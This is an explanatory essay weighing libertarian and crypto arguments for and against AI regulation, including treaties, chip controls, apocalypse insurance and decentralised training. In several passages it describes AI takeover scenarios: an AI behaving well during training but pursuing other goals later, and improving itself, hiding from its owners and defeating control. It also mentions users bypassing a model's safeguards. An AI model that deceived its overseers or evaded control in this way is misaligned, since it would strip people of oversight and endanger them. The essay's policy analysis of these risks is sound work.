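# Should libertarians and crypto supporters back AI regulation?

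## Why do some people who distrust the state make an exception for AI?

Libertarianism is a family of political views that puts individual liberty first. Libertarians disagree about many things, including whether there should be a state at all, but most presume that state coercion needs a strong justification, and that usually only preventing harm to others is strong enough. This libertarian presumption allows some laws but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants them.

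Cryptocurrency supporters also tend to distrust governments and banks. Bitcoin and its successors are digital money whose records sit on thousands of independently owned computers, so no bank or government can easily block a payment or create more of it. Fights with US politicians have given supporters more reasons for distrust. In *AI Populism* (2026), an episode of the crypto podcast Bankless, co-host Ryan Sean Adams was still recalling Senator Elizabeth Warren's promise, from 2023 and 2024, to build an "anti-crypto army".

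Libertarians and crypto supporters are divided over advanced AI. The investors Peter Thiel, Balaji Srinivasan and Marc Andreessen think legal limits on AI could concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, accepts some limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also accepts some. He has argued for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone.

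The proposed rules differ in how much force they involve. A transparency rule requires AI developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, but lets them build without permission. Liability, which Buterin has proposed for AI, is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Licensing goes further by requiring official permission to build or release a model. In a debate hosted by Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued over an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines. The most coercive rules are compute limits, which legally cap the specialised chips or the amount of computation that anyone may use to train or run AI. A treaty could impose such a cap worldwide. Libertarians may still object more to a less coercive rule. Many accept liability more easily than a reporting duty, even though liability can cost a company far more, because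 it falls only on people who have hurt someone.

Yudkowsky is a puzzling case because he passes over the milder rules and asks for the worldwide cap, despite having no fondness for government. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) opens with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke about all tax revenue resting on a gun held to somebody's head. Yudkowsky read the line as a child, and he still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein.

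### The Bankless interview

Many people in crypto first encountered Yudkowsky's argument on 20 February 2023, when Adams and his co-host David Hoffman released Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The hosts had planned to finish with a discussion of crypto, the metaverse and AI, but they never got to it. In Bankless' *Full Transcript*, Adams tells Yudkowsky near the end that discussing those topics now feels pointless.

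Yudkowsky saw no danger from ChatGPT itself. He worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and he explained it in terms familiar to investors. An ordinary person cannot beat the market's price for Microsoft stock, because the price already reflects whatever that person knows. Similarly, a human cannot find a better move than a strong chess program can. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over all of humanity on every subject.

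Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, but in his view nobody knows how to control what the finished system cares about. His main argument was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for spreading their genes, yet it produced people who use condoms and crave ice cream. An AI could likewise behave well during training and want something quite different once its circumstances change. He thought it could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for other purposes. Scientists normally discover such mistakes by making them, but he argued that the first big mistake with AI would leave nobody alive to try again.

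The evolution analogy shows that optimising hard for a goal need not produce a mind that has that goal, but it doesn't show how often AI training will go wrong, or how badly. Yudkowsky has said that Paul Christiano, a researcher who disagrees with him, holds a coherent technical view.

Yudkowsky was, if anything, gloomier about politics. Adams asked why countries couldn't simply agree to be careful and "put regulations on it". Yudkowsky compared the problem to a world in which people could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent, the detergent produced gold until the pile grew too large, and nobody could calculate how large was too large. He could not see how the United States and China would ever police such a thing together. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. But when Hoffman asked him to imagine controlling the whole decade,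 his first thought was to shut down every large cluster of AI chips. So he already favoured the ban but didn't believe that governments would enact one.

Adams recorded a warning for the start of the episode. "I'm leaving this episode shaken," he said, comparing himself to a patient given a terminal diagnosis. He wanted to refute his guest but admitted that he did not know enough to try. Hoffman, who said he tends to shrug these things off, was surprised at how hard it had hit Adams, although he too had run out of things to say by the end of the interview. Bankless episodes close with "action items" for listeners, and the only one Adams could think of was to look at MIRI, which had received donations from Buterin and others in crypto.

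In a follow-up session, the hosts put listeners' objections to Yudkowsky. Asked whether an AI might just leave Earth and ignore us, he said it could if it wanted to, but that making it care about us even slightly is as hard as making it care completely. Asked whether this was one more doomsday cult, he said nobody can find out how AI works by psychoanalysing the people who worry about it. Two of the exchanges touched on ideas that matter to crypto supporters. Hoffman raised the problem, familiar to his audience, that the more firmly everyone agrees to go slowly, the more there is to gain by breaking the agreement. Yudkowsky answered that the companies were already racing ahead, since neither Microsoft nor Google wanted to lose to the other. He also attacked open publication of AI research, which many programmers treat as a safeguard against concentrated power. He argued that publishing a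 dangerous method only lets more people cause the disaster, though he added that secrecy would not prevent it either.

### What the hosts have said since

The Bankless hosts remained alarmed and kept returning to the subject after inviting the economist Robin Hanson on to answer Yudkowsky. Adams introduced *AI DEBATE* (2025) by saying that the question of whether AI is a controllable tool or something like a new species had been "keeping me up at night" for the two years since Yudkowsky's visit. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, argued on the show that government regulation was the easiest way to buy time. Adams and Hoffman also hosted a debate on whether to regulate AI cautiously or to pursue it with minimal oversight, the position of effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible.

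None of that amounts to backing a law, and by May 2026 Adams sounded more worried about too much regulation than too little. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun on Bankless that one of his biggest fears was that "decelerationists" would win and kill the technology or drive it to another country, and he compared the danger to Germany's abandonment of nuclear power. He saw a New York bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals as part of the same agenda. He didn't side with the accelerationists either, and wanted a middle way he called "guided tech" and some grand bargain between the camps. But the measures he floated, such as a tax on AI output and a national wealth fund, would share out the money from AI without addressing the risk that had frightened him in 2023. Hoffman laid more of the blame for the public backlash on AI executives, who keep predicting mass job losses themselves.

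Neither host endorsed a safety law in that conversation, the 2023 interview or the follow-up. Yudkowsky had plainly scared them, but he had also told them that politics was hopeless, which gave them little reason to lobby.

### Yudkowsky's case for a treaty

Yudkowsky changed his mind about that within weeks of the interview, when he proposed an international ban in *TIME* magazine. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is his fullest attempt to reconcile the ban with his suspicion of the state. He wrote it after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and much of it is an argument against such attacks.

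Yudkowsky grants O'Rourke's point that a law is a threat of force, and that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it. But he distinguishes predictable force from unpredictable force. In a well-run country, the threats come from a short list of known sources, so people can learn the rules, obey them and not get shot. They have no such assurance with a bandit or a vigilante. Yudkowsky thinks most people would much rather live under predictable force, and that they are right, though he accepts that it can be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of the harvest.

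Then he sorts products by whom they can hurt:

- If a product endangers only customers who know what they are getting into, the state should by default stay out of it.
- If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live.
- If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties.

He can make an exception for AI without giving up his general outlook, since the libertarian presumption against state interference already has an exception for harm to others. He sees superintelligence as the extreme case of such harm because nobody can move away from it.

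Yudkowsky wants nothing smaller than a treaty because, he argues, stopping one AI project achieves almost nothing, whereas blocking one coal-fired power station at least keeps some carbon out of the air. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he leads, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used, since Nvidia, the main supplier, cannot make enough to meet demand. A country that banned data centres would be no safer from a superintelligence built in Iceland. Closing down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, Yudkowsky writes, but would only mean that everyone dies slightly later. He makes the same practical argument against violence, which he also expects to turn the public against his cause.

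That leaves a rule that applies everywhere. MIRI's draft treaty would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky states this bluntly because he thinks countries stumble into wars by misreading one another's threats. Some people object that a ban would need a world dictatorship. He answers that some made the same prediction about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, and that governments then slowed the spread of the bomb without one.

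The choice of rule also fits his low opinion of regulators. On Bankless he complained that US health agencies had obstructed hospitals' own COVID tests and learned little from the pandemic, and he doubted that any bureaucracy could tell real AI safety work from a show of it. A licensing agency would have to make that judgement for each model. A chip treaty would be far more coercive, but it would require less wisdom from its inspectors, who would mostly have to find and count hardware.

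Two steps in the argument look weak. The first is the claim that partial measures are worth nothing. If slowing AI down gives researchers time to make it safe, then a modest delay could save everyone, and the 5 per cent example is misleading. Yudkowsky's implicit answer comes from the interview, where he said that people could solve the problem in fifty years with unlimited retries; he expects no retries, however much time there is. Readers who are more hopeful about safety research have no reason to agree. The second is the move from predictable force to state force. A commenter beneath *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepts that predictable punishment beats vigilantism but points out that states can be capricious too, as when prosecutors choose whom to charge. A libertarian would want to know what keeps the supervisors of the world's AI chips within their rules, and the essay offers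 little on that beyond the nuclear precedent.

### Would the treaty hold?

Critics on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, dispute that precedent. They agree with him about violence but deny that international law can do what he needs it to do. North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. Ukraine agreed to give up its Soviet warheads in 1994 in return for written security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia still invaded.

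Their best point is that governments have a strong reason to cheat if they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win outright. Many do believe this, and the incentive exists even if they are mistaken. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, held back from nuclear war because each expected to lose it. Cheating may also be easier than it was with uranium. Enrichment plants are large and distinctive, but a determined state might spread AI training over many ordinary servers, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. In the worst case, the careful laboratories stop and the secretive governments carry on, much as the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

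Defenders of the treaty reply that North Korea, though highly motivated, took 21 years to get from signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test, and that a similar delay would be very valuable. They add that training a leading model on scattered, slower machines would take so many of them that other countries would probably notice. These are fair answers about detection, but they largely concede the point about incentives, because they rely on leaders behaving differently if they believed superintelligence could replace humanity. Yudkowsky himself says the great powers would have to fear superintelligence more than they dislike using military force to stop it. The treaty therefore looks workable once governments share his fears, so he has to persuade them first. He is more hopeful about that than he was in 2023. When the backers of a proposed US ban on new data centres asked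 for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence abroad could kill Americans just as easily, and they later added limits on chip exports. He concluded that politicians can be more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe.

### Apocalypse insurance

Another argument, known as apocalypse insurance, does not depend on trusting politicians. It is an attempt to condemn the conduct of AI companies on libertarian premises alone.

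Most libertarians would say that a factory owner who fills the air with lead dust has to pay for the damage, because the right to run a factory does not include a right to poison the neighbours. Some extend this principle from harm to the risk of harm. They argue that people who gamble with their neighbours' property, keep any winnings and could not cover the losses have taken something from those neighbours, even if the gamble succeeds. Limited liability, the rule that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, permits this on a large scale and so subsidises risk at other people's expense.

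Ordinary insurance removes the subsidy. Suppose a hundred people each have wealth W and a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 10W. Someone without insurance can lose at most W, so the risk costs that person 0.01W on average. The average damage is 0.01 × 10W = 0.1W, and victims bear the remaining 0.09W. If everyone must buy cover at the fair premium of 0.1W, the hundred premiums total 10W, enough to pay for the one accident expected on average. (Two or more will happen about 26 per cent of the time, so a real insurer would hold reserves or cover a bigger group.) Each person now bears the full cost of the risk, and the premium should fall to 0.05W for anyone who halves the chance of an accident, without an official having to decide which activities are safe enough.

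The insurance scheme fails for extinction because the victims would not be alive to claim, and no insurer could pay them if they were. Pooling risk fails too, since it depends on most members escaping the accident that ruins one of them. Worse, an insurer that understood this would sell the policy for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay out. The premium would then give an AI company almost no financial reason to avoid causing extinction.

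Under the proposed remedy, a developer that wants to expose everyone to a risk of death would first have to buy their consent at a price they accept. As a hypothetical example, if a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody, and each of 8 billion people would accept $1,000 to bear that risk, the developer would owe $8 trillion. That is well above the $4.5 trillion that Yudkowsky gives as the stock-market value of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. On this view, a developer that cannot pay has no more right to go ahead than a thief does.

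Nobody knows how to run such a market. Some people would refuse at any price, and a strict believer in individual rights would have to let a single refusal stop the project. Betting markets are the natural libertarian tool for setting the probability of extinction, but they have the same flaw as the insurance policy, because no one who bets on extinction can collect. A boycott of companies that do not pay could enforce the scheme without a state, but the world has no means of organising one. People who find the argument convincing can therefore still end up supporting a state-enforced shutdown as a last resort.

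In principle, though, apocalypse insurance fits the libertarian presumption more closely than Yudkowsky's treaty does, because it treats AI developers exactly as it treats the owner of the lead factory. But it provides no way to determine how large the danger is, and the verdict depends almost entirely on that. If the chance of extinction is one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, and everything else stays the same, each person's price falls to ten cents. The whole bill is $800 million, which a large AI company could pay.

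## What is the libertarian and crypto case against regulating AI?

Many opponents of regulation think AI is very unlikely to kill people. Others take the danger seriously but expect regulation to fail, to protect the biggest companies, or to give governments a dangerous amount of power.

### The danger is overstated

Eight weeks after Yudkowsky's interview, the economist Robin Hanson gave the other side in Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023). He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario needs a whole series of unlikely events:

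- Somebody gives an AI the task of improving itself.
- It finds a way to improve faster than all the world's other AIs put together.
- The method works on a very wide range of tasks.
- The method keeps working until the AI is many orders of magnitude better.
- The owners notice nothing.
- The AI turns from a tool into an agent with plans of its own.
- Its goals drift until they have nothing to do with what the owners wanted.
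- By the time anyone objects, it can hide from or defeat every attempt to control it.

Hanson thinks each of these assumptions is somewhat unlikely and that all of them together are very unlikely. He told Bankless that most technology advances through many small improvements, most of which help with only a few tasks.

Hanson gave no numbers. If each of the eight had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 256. But they aren't independent, since an AI that had already made the great leap would find it much easier to fool its owners. If the first had an even chance and each later one had a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 24 per cent. Some of the list also looks less convincing now. Hanson said that most AI systems are not agents and that self-improvement usually disappoints,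 but companies now sell agents and use their models to help build the next ones. His doubts about one AI suddenly outrunning all the others hold up better, because the others are improving too.

Hanson thinks of AIs as our descendants and expects their values to drift away from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He doesn't promise that humans will stay in charge. He thinks a war between humans and machines is far more likely than a takeover by a single AI, though he can just as easily imagine alliances that include both humans and machines. Mostly he expects peaceful change. He predicts that companies will build AIs to fill human jobs, so the AIs will resemble us, and that if they displace us it will be "fair and square", through trade and competition, much as cars displaced horses.

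A libertarian cannot easily call lawful competition a harm. But Hanson admits that our AI descendants might take things instead of trading for them, and people with nothing left to sell would depend on the AIs continuing to respect property. Info-Tech Research Group later published an interview with him titled *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*.

In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. He objects to their definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which he thinks makes every very intelligent system an agent by definition. He points out that Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. He holds that language models only predict, and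 that programmers use traditional, understandable methods to design the parts that turn them into agents. This is the weakest part of the review, because in most current agents the language model itself writes the plan and chooses each step, and developers train it by rewarding finished tasks.

Chilson is more persuasive about complexity. Markets, societies and ecosystems respond to whatever anyone does to them, and some are impossible to predict accurately, however fast the computer. A superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty that defeats human planners. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could run the world smoothly. But wrecking a complex system takes much less foresight than running one, and humans have driven many species to extinction without being able to predict how an ecosystem will behave.

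Marc Andreessen is blunter in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He writes that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a program doesn't need to be alive to beat people who are trying to win, as chess programs reliably do. His argument is stronger when he asks what evidence would show the pessimists to be wrong, although he doesn't say what evidence would change his own mind.

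Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, or if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI that obeys them.

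If money earned no interest, these terms would be fair at a 50 per cent chance of doom, because Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and would have to repay $200 half the time. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, the break-even chance is about 35 per cent. Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent, the rate at which $100 would have doubled anyway. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he reports paying a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, $250 in return for $500 due on the same date as Yudkowsky's repayment. He still scoffs at the idea that AI will cause extinction, and says that people who believed it would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years.

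The bets are good evidence of Caplan's confidence but poor evidence about AI. A pessimist who spends the money has to repay it if the world survives, and one who saves it gains almost nothing. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and borrows to the limit would expect an 80 per cent chance of ruin. Yudkowsky said he was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world. The bet doesn't answer the question Yudkowsky had asked a year earlier, in Caplan (2016), about which of Yudkowsky's premises Caplan denied, starting with the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal.

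The economist Tyler Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to name investments that would profit from their forecasts. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that people worried about AI safety mostly gave him optimistic advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. This advice fits their argument, part of which is that AI will become very powerful.

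### Nobody can see far enough ahead

Cowen's own case does not depend on the danger being small. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do when it was introduced. It helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still take it "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts long chains of argument about doom because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts.

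He then addresses the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. He also saw no prospect of international cooperation and did not want to wait for a Chinese version of the technology. He does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some.

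This agnosticism should apply to good outcomes too, yet Cowen predicts that the good will "considerably outweigh" the bad. Short-run predictions may also be possible when long-run ones aren't. An engineer may be able to tell that a particular reactor will melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. And people who know little about a danger often have reason to delay or to learn more. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner compares the two options of shutting AI down and going ahead regardless to the positions of the two loudest camps during COVID. He prefers a crash programme of safety research, modelled on the one that produced the vaccines.

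The sceptics have a stronger point when they argue that uncertainty is also a problem for regulators, because nobody can prove that an AI is safe if nobody can foresee what it will do. Cowen asks in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) what proof would allow work to resume after a pause, and warns that politicians might extend it indefinitely. Hanson sees a precedent in nuclear power. He told Bankless that, from about 1970, regulators kept raising its safety requirements whenever there was money left to spend on safety, so it never became cheaper than the alternatives. He expects people to demand reassurances about AI that nobody can give for decades, and he would oppose a pause even if the whole world could enforce it.

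Nuclear power is a fair warning about how regulators behave, and anyone proposing a pause should say in advance what would end it. But even the worst reactor accident leaves survivors who can change the rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks a democratic government should mostly react to problems as the public notices them, even though he told Robert Wiblin that he expects some form of superintelligence within twenty years and worries about AI-designed bioweapons. His approach is sensible for harms that start small, but it offers little protection against the kind of first mistake Yudkowsky fears, which leaves no survivors.

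By 2026 Cowen was more specific about his fears. The summary of his March column in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", warns that America's enemies will not slow down. But the closing passage, which he reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as proof that the United States can do great harm, and he wants both faster technology and some of the old libertarian and New Left suspicion of the military.

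Federal officials ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 model from everyone who was not a US citizen because they believed users had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic disputed this, but could comply only by taking the model down. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen, who discloses that he sits on an Anthropic advisory board, says a move like this could cripple AI progress around the world. In a later column, he says "Not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. These claims are in tension. The order should also trouble libertarians who assume that blocking a licensing law keeps the government from deciding which models are available, because Washington used an export control to take one off the market.

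### Rules protect the companies they cover

Andreessen's main political argument, in his a16z essay, is that established companies are using a moral case made by sincere people to get AI rules that keep competitors out, which is regulatory capture. Economists call this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that helped sustain Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle, and bootleggers made money from the ban. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers sold as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

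Licensing could plausibly favour large companies over start-ups. If a licence cost $5 million in tests and legal fees, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. But Dodd-Frank is weaker evidence than Andreessen suggests, because banks can grow for many reasons and he does not show how large they would have become without the law.

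Some critics of AI companies go further and call the warnings a sales pitch or a trick to win protection. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers them convincingly in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. He also finds that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed the danger in 2013, before the company existed and before he worked in technology. Alexander lists people who left AI companies to sound the alarm, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

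This refutes the charge of bad faith, but Andreessen's argument can hold without it. He says that bootleggers usually win even when the Baptists are sincere, and even when they are right. A company can honestly fear AI and still lobby for the version of a law that suits it. Each rule should therefore be judged by how it distributes its costs. Requiring permission for every model would hit small developers hardest, while a transparency rule that applied only to the largest companies would do little to keep newcomers out.

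Andreessen also argues that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Libertarians often make a milder version of this complaint about drug regulators, and with good reason, because it is worse for a government to forbid a cure than to fail to provide one. But the manifesto leaves out anyone AI might kill. 404 Media also points out that venture capitalists such as Andreessen gain the most when markets alone decide how AI develops, so his bootlegger test applies to him as well.

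### Enforcement concentrates power

Many people in crypto worry most about what a government could do with its new powers. Andreessen says that on social media, rules against plainly terrible content led agencies and activists to demand ever more censorship. He expects AI to become the "control layer" for nearly everything, so whoever decides what it may say would have enormous influence. This is a serious objection to laws about what chatbots may say, but a weaker one to a rule about counting chips, unless that rule leads to laws about speech.

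Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, thinks the people asking for safety rules really want control. In December 2023, on Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he said he expects many AIs, each funded by a community that trusts it much as believers trust a deity, so that no government or company has a monopoly. He argued that much of the talk about doom instead imagines AI as a single vengeful god.

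Srinivasan gave two reasons for thinking that people could keep these AIs in check. First, computers cannot build or maintain themselves, so an AI would need many cooperative humans, or agile robots that he said did not yet exist. Second, if developers publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, anyone can search them for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers at FAR AI had already beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that would not fool a good human player. Srinivasan conjectured that every AI might have "power words" that shut it down.

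The host, Nathan Labenz, saw a significant chance that AIs would become independent enough to drive world history themselves. Even with better evidence about robots, another problem would remain, because having many AIs prevents a monopoly but also means that nobody can stop the most reckless owner. Srinivasan himself predicts a "war of the gods". Bystanders who never chose a side could die in such a war. A flaw that lets a defender disable an AI could also let an attacker disable the defender's AI.

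Peter Thiel expresses the fear of central control in religious terms. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* reported on recordings of them. In his reading of the Bible, the Antichrist is a ruler who wins power over the world by promising peace and safety. Thiel thinks such a figure would now talk constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and offer to stop dangerous science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure.

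Without the theology, the claim is that frightened people will accept a world government they would otherwise refuse, and that nobody could escape it afterwards. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion on secular grounds. He told Bankless that experts and officials around the world already copy one another's rules on nuclear energy and medical ethics without any world government, and that they could go on agreeing to forbid things for thousands of years. He said they might even ban colonies around other stars, because colonists would be beyond their control.

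Both are right that emergency powers tend to outlive emergencies. But neither argument is evidence about whether the emergency is real, and Thiel's can make any warning look like a bid for power. Thiel is also an odd person to make this argument, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.

Alexander tries to focus the argument on specific rules. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to limit AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centres that train AIs would publish basic facts about their work and let inspectors verify what code they run.

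Alexander compares this to the way the United States controls medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug makers and pharmacies also have to register, submit to inspections and prove their premises are secure, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. The system irritates doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly imposed several controls on chip buyers that Plan A doesn't include, and that he heard no protest from the people who now warn of tyranny.

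Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the comparison fails because AI chips are "omni-use". Hardly anyone has a reason to make Xanax at home, but AI chips are specialised versions of the processors that billions of people own. They predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal threshold, developers would train AIs on those chips, and officials would lower the threshold again. Defenders replied that specialised chips are far more efficient for training, and that the law often draws arbitrary lines. One pointed out that US regulators tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. Critics answered that the cases differ because buyers will pay for more computing power but not for more rodent hair.

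The objectors have the stronger argument over the long run. Alexander says that a leading AI chip costs $40,000 and that the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $1,100 in ten years, which a hobbyist could easily afford. Regulators would then have to let home computers exceed the old limit or extend the rules to them. Plan A anticipates this problem. It estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would now take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. If production were on course to double, Plan A would consider tradable limits on consumer hardware or chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Several readers found the second idea more alarming than registration, because it would put a restriction inside their own machines.

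Plan A also differs from a pharmacy because its chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either Washington or Beijing halt their work at any time. That would help each government trust the other, but it would also let either one shut down much of the world's AI, and the comparison with Xanax doesn't show that this power would be safe.

Alexander's best reply is that power may concentrate even without regulation. If one company wins the race to superintelligence, he expects that it will merge with the most ambitious parts of its government, or that one will overpower the other. Plan A would slow the leaders and make companies publish their methods, and it predicts about ten serious competitors in three to six countries by 2035. But it would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander considers a real loss of freedom. He also concedes that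 a less idealistic government could pass that ban without requiring companies to share research.

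## Could defensive technology, decentralised AI or narrower rules do the job?

People who take AI's dangers seriously but distrust regulators have options short of a world treaty, and some of these need no new law.

### Decentralised AI

Decentralised AI spreads the training or running of a model across many independently owned machines, and a crypto token often pays the owners. Bittensor is a prominent example. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counts 128 "subnets" on it, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Miners do the work and validators score it. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and shares them out according to the scores, with 41 per cent going to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner. At March 2026 prices this came to about $1.2 million a day, or roughly $9,400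 for an average subnet. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.)

The scores determine who gets paid within a subnet, but the size of the total payout depends on investors. Since November 2025, the subnets that attract the most investment have received the most new tokens. This can raise money quickly for popular projects, but the formula doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous.

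Bittensor's most impressive product is Covenant-72B, which in March 2026 was the largest language model that separate groups had trained together over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how they accepted work from people they had no reason to trust. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps on an assigned batch of text, then uploaded the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. A validator applied some of these updates and measured whether the model got better at predicting text. An update received a negative score if it helped more with random text than with the batch assigned to its sender, who had probably copied someone else's work.

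Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per fragment. Meta used about 80 times as many for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023. So decentralised training works, but it is years behind the frontier.

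Building AI in the open doesn't require a token either. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model being trained on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Anyone can follow the training logs. By the same rule of thumb, training this model takes about five times as many operations as training Covenant-72B.

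Covenant-72B wasn't a project for hobbyists either. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which would cost $320,000 at the price Alexander gives for a leading chip. Everyone also stored their updates with Cloudflare, an American company that a US court could order to stop hosting them. The company behind the model left Bittensor a month after the model was announced. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company's founder complains that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, still held authority over the network. Steeves denied one of the main charges, that he had cut off the company's token payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

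If later networks fixed these problems, they would make it harder for one company or government to control AI, as Srinivasan wants. But they would do nothing to make a model safe, and they would make a dangerous one much harder to stop. The feature that keeps governments from blocking a Bitcoin payment would also keep them from switching off a model that was helping people design viruses. For now, anyone who wants to train a large model this way still needs racks of specialised chips, so regulators could enforce a compute limit. Once the necessary hardware was cheap and common, decentralised AI could let developers avoid regulation, but it would not make regulation unnecessary.

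### Open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights creates a similar problem without any network, because nobody can recall the copies. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) thinks this drawback is worth accepting. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and argues that the people who defend critical infrastructure need broad access to capable models.

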